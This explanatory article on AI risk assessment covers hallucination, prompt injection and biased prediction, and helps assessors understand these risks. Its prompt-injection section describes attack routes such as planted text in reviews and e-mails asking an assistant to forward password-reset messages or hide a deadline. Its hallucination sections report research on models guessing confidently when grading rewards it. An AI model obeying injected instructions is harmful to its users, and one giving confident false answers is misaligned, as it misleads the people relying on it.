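# Hallucination, Prompt Injection and Biased Prediction in AI Risk Assessment

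## What does an AI risk assessment assess?

An AI risk assessment systematically examines what can go wrong when an organisation uses an AI system, how likely each failure is, and how much damage it would cause. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies assess a system before they use it and again while it runs, in some cases because the law requires it. The result is usually a register that lists the risks, rates each one and records what the organisation plans to do about it.

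Hallucination, prompt injection and biased prediction recur as entries in these registers. Hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider's text makes a model depart from the instructions of its operator or user. The attacker may type the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide it in a web page or e-mail that the model reads while working. Biased prediction occurs when a model's errors or outcomes differ systematically between groups in a way that people consider unfair or the law forbids. For example, a hiring model might reject qualified older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. Hallucination and prompt injection mainly concern large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the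 next word or word fragment. Biased prediction is an older problem and also affects scoring models that produce no text.

### From cause to harm

Suppose a company's chatbot states a refund rule that doesn't exist, a customer relies on it, and the company pays. An assessor needs to separate the parts of this episode, although people tend to call the whole of it "the risk". The cause is that the model generates likely-sounding text and nobody connected it to the written refund policy. The failure mode, or the specific way the system went wrong, is hallucination. The event is what happened on a particular day, when the chatbot promised this customer a refund within 90 days and she bought a ticket because of it. The consequence is the payment and the staff time spent on the dispute. The affected party is the company, or the customer if the company refuses to honour the promise. OWASP's *LLM09:2025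 Misinformation* gives a similar example, in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers and a lawsuit against the airline succeeded.

The separation matters because different remedies act on different links. Connecting the chatbot to the real policy addresses the cause. Having a clerk check every claim before payment protects the company's money but leaves the chatbot as unreliable as before. The company could also lose the same sum through prompt injection, if an attacker planted text in a customer review that the chatbot reads, telling it to offer generous refunds. A better-written policy page would do little to stop that.

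Failure modes can involve people as well as software. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, define them as "recurring patterns of sociotechnical breakdown" that contribute to harm or the risk of it, anywhere from design to use. They surveyed 960 people in the United States, using scenarios that drew on reported incidents. Participants widely recognised failures visible in a system's output, such as hallucinations, but were often unaware of upstream failures, such as problematic data collection by developers. An assessor who builds a risk register by asking staff what they have noticed will probably miss upstream failures too. That omission matters for biased prediction because bias often enters a system through its data.

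### Probability and severity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines it as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

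The ISO wording mentions neither harm nor probability. An effect can be welcome or unwelcome, and NIST follows ISO in allowing for consequences that are positive, negative or both, while the Act's definition covers only harm. The more important difference for AI is whose loss counts. If a lender's model wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants from one district, the lender has a risk under the ISO definition to the extent that the refusals disturb one of its objectives, such as profit, compliance or a commitment to fair treatment. Under the Act's definition, harm to the applicants counts even if the lender never notices it.

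Neither NIST's definition nor the Act's prescribes a formula for combining the two quantities. The simplest is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss. With figures invented for illustration, let the chatbot answer 10,000 refund questions a month and make up a rule in 1% of them. If one in five customers who receive a false rule acts on it, at an average cost of $100, the expected loss is:

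10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × $100 = $2,000 a month

This is the inherent risk, the risk before the company applies any controls. Suppose the company adds a check that compares each answer with the written policy and stops four-fifths of the false ones. The remaining $400 a month is the residual risk. This figure is less certain than the inherent risk because it depends on the same estimates plus an assumption about how well the check works, which the company can't know without testing it.

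NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion profile for generative AI also known as AI 600-1, warns that risks are harder to estimate because outsiders can see little of the training data and the science of AI measurement is immature. It also describes the downstream scale and impact of false output as difficult to estimate, because the output may be put to so many uses.

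The same model also carries different risks in different uses. Organisations once trained a separate model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so assessing the model was much the same as assessing its use. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so assessing the model is no longer enough to assess each use. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that produces false summaries at a fairly low rate. That rate may be of little concern when someone wants the gist of a film review but serious when the document is a legal contract. Hallucination may not matter at all in a brainstorming session for fiction. Prompt attacks also become less important when a model serves only an organisation's own staff under controls, while misuse becomes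 more important when the prompt includes content from end users.

Banks already rate a model's risk according to its use. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases the inherent risk rating on how heavily the business relies on the model's output, how much errors would harm the business, how complex the model is and whether the necessary controls are feasible. A vendor can therefore supply test results but not the risk rating, because most of these factors depend on the customer.

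### Error, attack and skew

Hallucination is error under uncertainty. NIST calls it confabulation and describes it as a natural result of generative models approximating the statistical patterns of their training data, since a statistically likely sentence may be false. It can happen without anyone intending it. An assessor can measure the rate of false answers on a sample of ordinary questions and expect roughly the same rate in use as long as the questions stay similar.

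That reasoning does not hold for prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the input. An attacker who fails with one wording can try another, and will concentrate on systems that hold something worth stealing. A model may handle ten thousand ordinary queries without incident and still be compromised by the first competent attacker. The probability of a successful attack depends on the model's resistance, who wants to attack it, how often they can try and what the model can access.

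Biased prediction is systematic skew. It may not be visible in any single decision, such as one rejected application, so assessors have to compare groups. A model can be accurate on average and still be much less accurate for a small group. Measuring bias also requires a baseline, because NIST points out that a system causes harm by making things worse than some baseline. When the harm is a disparity between groups, NIST adds, people can reasonably disagree about which baseline is right. It therefore favours examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would be with no AI system. This cautious choice leaves out systems that help everyone but help one group far more, which some assessors would still consider unfair.

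### Where the harm falls

Consequences fall into five domains. The examples below show how each can arise from one of the three failures.

- **Legal:** a court orders an airline to compensate a traveller whom its chatbot misinformed.
- **Operational:** a coding assistant reports a security flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it, a scenario that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes.
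- **Reputational:** customers stop trusting a bank after its assistant repeatedly misstates the terms of their loans.
- **Financial:** an assistant with access to payments follows instructions hidden in an invoice and sends money to a fraudster.
- **Societal:** speakers of a minority language get worse answers from systems that public services have come to depend on.

The domains overlap. A lawsuit, for example, is a legal matter that also costs money, takes up staff time and may attract press coverage. An assessor who enters the same settlement under both "legal" and "financial" and then adds the columns has counted it twice. It is safer to record each loss once and note every domain it affects.

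The definition of risk affects how far an assessment counts harm to people outside the organisation doing it. The rating that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe reflects the risk to the financial institution, and the consequences they list are legal, regulatory, reputational and financial. Harm to an applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down affects that rating only indirectly, through a complaint, a regulator or a news story. Li and colleagues count more affected parties: users, third parties such as the subject of a faked image, communities and society at large.

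Some harms do not show up in any single organisation's assessment. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the repeated use of one model across consequential decisions such as hiring and lending, which makes correlated failures (failures that happen together because they share a cause) more likely. If ten employers screen applicants with the same flawed model, all ten may wrongly reject the same person, but each employer sees only its own modest number of mistaken rejections.

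### How the catalogues classify the three failures

Assessors usually work from published catalogues of risk, but the categories for hallucination, prompt injection and biased prediction differ from one catalogue to another.

NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve risks. One is confabulation, and another combines harmful bias with undesirable uniformity of output. Prompt injection appears under information security, not as a separate risk. A footnote suggests grouping the risks more broadly, with confabulation and harmful bias as technical malfunctions and information security as misuse by humans.

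OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose "top ten" lists are common reference points in software security. The current edition of its list for language model applications (OWASP, 2026), published on August 3, 2026, places prompt injection first and misinformation, which includes hallucination, seventh. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools as well as producing text. Hidden prompts come under "agent goal hijack" in that list. The nearest entry to hallucination is "human-agent trust exploitation", which covers confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions.

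IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by origin into input, inference (when a trained model is running), output and non-technical risks. It lists hallucination as an output risk, under robustness. IBM's online atlas lists prompt injection as an inference risk and separates bias in the input data from bias in the output. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a synthesis of earlier catalogues, classifies each risk by subject and by cause. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment, so it separates attacks from errors directly.

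| Catalogue | Hallucination | Prompt injection | Biased prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Confabulation | Within information security | Harmful bias or homogenization |
| OWASP language model list, 2026 | Within misinformation (7th) | Own entry (1st) | No entry |
| OWASP agent list, 2025 | Nearest: human-agent trust exploitation | Within agent goal hijack | No entry |
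| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Output, robustness | Inference | Split between input and output |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, by subject | Misinformation | Privacy and security | Discrimination and toxicity |

The disagreement over bias is the one most likely to mislead an assessor. NIST treats bias as a risk in its own right, while OWASP's list for language models includes it only in connection with other risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports biased data as one cause of misinformation and biased content as one possible result of prompt injection. A company that uses a language model to rank job applicants could therefore address all ten OWASP entries without comparing how the model treats men and women. If its risk register covered only those entries, it would omit what may be the company's largest exposure. Bias has no entry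 of its own because the list is meant for security, and Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, notes that OWASP covers fairness in a separate testing guide.

Schemes can also use similar names for risks of different scope. OWASP's "misinformation" covers incomplete and misleading output as well as fabrication, provided it is credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action. In 2023 the corresponding entry was "overreliance", which concerned the user's behaviour more than the model's output. NIST still treats over-reliance as a separate risk. OWASP's "prompt injection" is broader than the deliberate attack defined above, because it includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour by accident. Some of the incidents counted under one scheme therefore need to be reclassified before the counts can be used under another.

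OWASP's rankings also need careful reading. For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. This incident record made up a quarter of the weighting, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. Voters put prompt injection first, but a ranking by raw incident count would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

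OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to security teams' efforts to prevent them, which leave fewer successful attacks to reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat, and the count alone cannot settle which explanation is true. Either way, a risk's position on the OWASP list reflects its priority for the field as a whole. An assessor who copies that position into the "likelihood" column is recording something closer to practitioners' collective opinion than to a probability for the system being assessed.

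Catalogues also change over time. The code LLM06 meant "excessive agency" in OWASP's 2025 edition and means "unbounded consumption" in the 2026 one, so a finding recorded without its year may now point to the wrong risk. IBM's March 2025 paper matches hallucination to "overreliance", a title OWASP had replaced the previous November. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice concerns the main framework, and the entries for confabulation and harmful bias are in a separate document, the 2024 profile.

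## Why do language models hallucinate, and how often?

The catalogues give hallucination a single entry, but it covers two kinds of false statement that need different checks. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt, while extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains one. They also asked it for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

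A news summary that misreports the article in the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination. Invented software packages and invented court citations, for which judges have sanctioned lawyers, are extrinsic. An assessor can find an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the output with the input, but needs an independent source to find an extrinsic one.

### Why training produces false statements

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting "base model" so that it answers questions helpfully and accurately. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces hallucinations and why post-training fails to remove them.

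One might expect a model to state no falsehoods if its training text contained none. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and recognising it. Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the model's answer counts as "valid" when that probability is above 1/|E| and as "error" otherwise. The result is a lower limit on how often the model generates falsehoods:

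err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items the model misclassifies. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- **δ** (delta) is a gap in calibration. It compares the share of the model's own output that scores above the 1/|E| threshold with the share of training text that does, and takes the difference.

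The proof covers the two ways the model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents that text with a probability of 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as the test presents it. The model can also fail by giving valid texts too low a probability. Suppose 10% of the training distribution consists of texts to which the model gives a probability at or below 1/|E|. If δ is near zero, such texts must also make up about 10% of what the model generates. Nearly all of that 10% must be false, because it includes at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|.

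A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misclassified 10% of test items and had a δ of 1% (both figures invented), it would give false answers at least 18% of the time.

The argument depends on δ being small. Pretraining reduces δ, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling its above-threshold probabilities up or down. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

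### Facts that appear once

How well a model does on the recognition test depends on the subject. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't infer one person's from other people's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

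The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text left out altogether, an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, a model that has seen many birthdays only once will be asked about birthdays it has never seen. This does not imply that the model gets the one-off facts wrong, as it may have memorised all of them.

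The minimum is only "about" the singleton rate because the full theorem subtracts 2/|E|, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that rate, where N is the number of training examples. The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, which weakens the guarantee considerably. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum in the birthday example is about 18% if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

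Models also hallucinate for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the letters in a word partly because it processes text in chunks, such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and they can give wrong answers to questions that are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says.

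The singleton argument explains invented references less well. Authors and publishers mention a work in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, an assessor can't predict the error rate for a subject only from how often its facts appear in print.

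### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other, WildBench, gave partial credit.

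*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in Nature, shows the effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but scored slightly lower than o4-mini on accuracy alone.

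A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose the person setting the test wants answers only when the model is more than 75% confident. The general rule is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for an error, where t is the confidence threshold. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score:

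p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The average score for answering is above zero only when p is above 0.75. At 60% confidence, an answer loses 0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. At 90%, it gains 0.6. Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to state the penalty in the question so that the model can take it into account. They want this done in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of accuracy scores.

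### Objections and later tests

The lower limit applies to calibrated base models, which almost nobody deploys. Kalai and colleagues accept this and point out that a program with a fixed database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, reports the same condition in an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, under which hallucination is unavoidable if the model is calibrated and the training data leave out enough facts. An assessor therefore can't enter the 20% from the birthday example in a risk register as a product's hallucination rate. The example explains why models tend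 to hallucinate, but finding the rate in a finished product requires testing that product.

The argument about grading is harder to confirm, since a model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact or because training has rewarded guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them in an experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, where the model's ability is nearly the same but the honest response differs.

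Developers also set incentives. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, which can penalise errors in its own training however public leaderboards score them. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with such a penalty. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" to the four options. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the researchers varied the score for abstaining. By the same arithmetic as above, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the score for abstaining.

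| Score for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: "I don't know" | Granite: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% | 100% |

The results follow the incentives closely. At −0.5 the threshold equals the 25% chance of a blind guess among four options, so a model never gains by abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite, which got about 47% right before this training, abstained on most questions once the threshold rose to 50% and on all of them at 65%. This is good evidence that scoring can change how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmarks. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a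 few points mean little.

Incentives also had no effect on a behaviour the model hardly ever tried. Before training, Granite almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics problems, so there were almost no such answers to reward, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues first had to teach it the response from examples.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models leaned towards answering or abstaining just before the first word of a reply. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the necessary information. Comparing the two leanings separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models held some information about what they couldn't answer. They still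 leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average (range 11% to 41%). Parts of the earlier layers built up the tendency to answer, and parts of the later layers that favoured abstaining were often too weak to reverse it.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination of this kind is a failure of control, not of knowledge. This fits the account of Kalai and colleagues, since a model rewarded for guessing during training might show the same internal pattern. But the study didn't vary the training, so it doesn't prove that account. It also concerns unanswerable questions, so its conclusion may not apply to a model that has learned a wrong date, which may have no internal sign of doubt.

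### Reading a published hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models have no search or other tools and are instructed to abstain unless they are confident. A separate AI model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100 and a model that always abstains scores 0.

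The published "hallucination rate" has a different denominator, dividing wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including partly correct answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The model therefore answered 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact value could lie anywhere between 51% and 63%.

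Reading 57% as the share of all answers that are false would overstate the problem more than fourfold. The results for two older models show that the reverse mistake is also possible. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku come from the November 2025 question set, so only the relationships within each row can be compared with those for Fable 5.2. The two middle columns are calculated from the published scores, and "answers given" excludes partly correct answers.

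| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 because it usually abstained when it lacked the answer. But it got so few questions right that a slightly larger share of its answers were wrong than of GPT-5's. The lowest rate in the current results is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Gemini therefore answered at most 4% of all questions incorrectly, no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share. A low rate does not show that a model answered many questions correctly, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

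An expected-loss calculation like the one for the refund chatbot requires wrong answers as a share of all questions, while someone deciding whether to rely on an answer without checking it needs them as a share of the answers given. The published hallucination rate is most useful for estimating how errors change as questions get harder. If a model knew the answers to only 30% of a company's questions, a 57% hallucination rate would make about 40% of all responses wrong, and a 4% rate would make about 3% wrong. Both figures assume the rate stays the same on new material, which it may not.

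A particular product's error rate may be higher or lower than these figures. Jackson and colleagues chose questions only an expert could answer and removed the search tools that many products have, but they also told the models to abstain when unsure, which a company's own instructions may not do. The assessor should therefore test the finished system on a sample of real questions and record correct answers, errors and abstentions separately. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. Even if 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate could be about 1%, the figure assumed for the refund chatbot.

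Using an AI model to mark the answers saves labour but adds a little error. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on facts about his own life, which he could check himself. The best AI judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of hallucinations they caught with the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations. That is good enough for comparing models, but when hallucinations are rare, wrongly flagging even a few correct answers can distort the measured hallucination rate.

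The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67 a year later, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy. Incentives have also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists the test as one of nine in the company's headline index, so a prominent ranking penalises wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed. It is unclear whether this contributed to the improvement, because models also learned many more facts over the same period.

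### Medicine and law

General scores are a weak guide to performance in a specialist field. In the 2025 results, models from three laboratories led in the six subject areas, so the best model for health questions was not always the best for law.

There is no standard rate for medicine either. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations. They defined and measured hallucination so differently that the reviewers did not combine them into one figure. The exam results from Jha and colleagues show that the error rate also depends on the set-up. Before any abstention training, Qwen got 32.5% of the questions wrong when it had to choose one of the four answers and 27.3% wrong when it could also choose "I don't know". Neither figure measures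 errors in treating patients, where questions don't come with a list of options and a plausible wrong answer may be much more dangerous than an obvious one.

Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. It has 120 private tasks across 24 areas of practice, and three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This reflects the effect of a hallucination on legal work better than a quiz score does, since one invented clause can make an otherwise excellent memo unusable. But models can fail tasks for other reasons, so the overall failure rate does not measure how often they hallucinate.

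### What technical controls achieve

Uncertainty detection means looking for signs that the model is guessing. In the simplest method, the system generates two answers to the same question, asks the model whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues tried this on the SimpleQA questions with four models that were leading in late 2025.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Wrong, of answers still given |
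|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 37% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also discarded some correct answers, so a leaderboard that counted only accuracy would have ranked every model lower for using it. The remaining errors are harder to catch because the model gave much the same false answer twice. The check also takes more computation because it requires generating and comparing two answers to each question.

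The models abstained more as the stated penalty for a mistake rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. A deployer who writes "only answer if you are certain" into the instructions can expect some improvement but would need to test how much.

Nguyen and colleagues used the model's internal activity instead of a second answer. A small add-on that read selected parts of the network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did on its own. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, and the gains carried over to models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have.

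Abstention training makes the model itself more cautious about answering. In the medical exam experiment, the strongest setting cut Qwen's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. About 18% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who handles the 41% of questions that the model no longer answers. A knowledgeable person could take them over, which would reduce errors but use staff time. Otherwise, customers go without help, and the risk register should record that as a drawback of the control.

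Retrieval gives the model relevant documents through a web search or the company's own files. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination, and it is the obvious remedy when the missing fact is written down somewhere. It does little for mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the model already has all the information it needs. Nor does it remove a model's learned tendency to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search quality also depends on the model's existing knowledge because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the model has to understand the terms and acronyms in a question to look them up efficiently. Searching the web also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection.

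## How does prompt injection work, and how likely is it to succeed?

When an assistant searches the web, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and pages written by strangers into one sequence of text for the model to continue. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but nothing enforces the boundary between instructions and data. If a fetched page contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Hidden text in a CV can influence an AI screening tool in the same way.

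The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can reliably prevent this with a "parameterised query", which separates commands from data so that the database never runs a user's entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that language models have no such separation. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks.

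The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" on September 12, 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The post discussed examples Riley Goodside had published the day before, in which text submitted for translation made the model do something other than translate it. The result was harmless. In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection.

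Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get the model past its own safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In prompt injection, a third party turns the model against its user or operator. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two often dismiss injection because they don't mind if a model embarrasses the company that built it. The boundary is less clear when a user types text to override the operator's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, classifies this as direct prompt injection.

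### What an attacker can reach

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three properties that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

An e-mail assistant can easily have all three, since it reads the user's mailbox, receives messages from anyone and can send messages itself. An attacker could e-mail it a request to forward the user's password-reset messages. If the assistant couldn't send anything out, it might still follow the request, but the attacker would receive nothing. Loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click can also send data out, and these channels are easy to overlook.

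Willison lists flaws of this kind in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others, including the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability known as EchoLeak. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. A user who connects tools from several suppliers may recreate the combination, and no single vendor can then fix it.

The trifecta covers the conditions for data theft, but other harms don't require all three. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a marketing e-mail makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data has left the mailbox. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session without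 human approval. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, said in a talk that this rule is helpful but incomplete, because researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

To judge severity, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The severity of an attack on the refund chatbot then depends much more on the chatbot's permissions than on its model. If it can only write text, an attacker can make it state a false policy. If it can look up any customer's record, the worst case is a leak of the whole customer database. If it can issue refunds, the worst case is the largest refund it can issue multiplied by the number it can issue before somebody notices. An assessor can work out these worst cases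 without knowing how likely an attack is.

### Why the likelihood is not a fixed frequency

Likelihood is harder to estimate because an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

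1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the formula gives a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and exceeds 99% after 500, so a model that resists 99% of attacks offers little protection against an attacker who can try 500 times.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success rate. It overestimates the rate when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. For example, if 10% of attempts succeed against one task in ten and none succeed against the other nine, the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak task and none of the others, so the success rate per task is 10%, not the 63% the formula gives. The formula underestimates the rate when the attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises from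 one attempt to the next.

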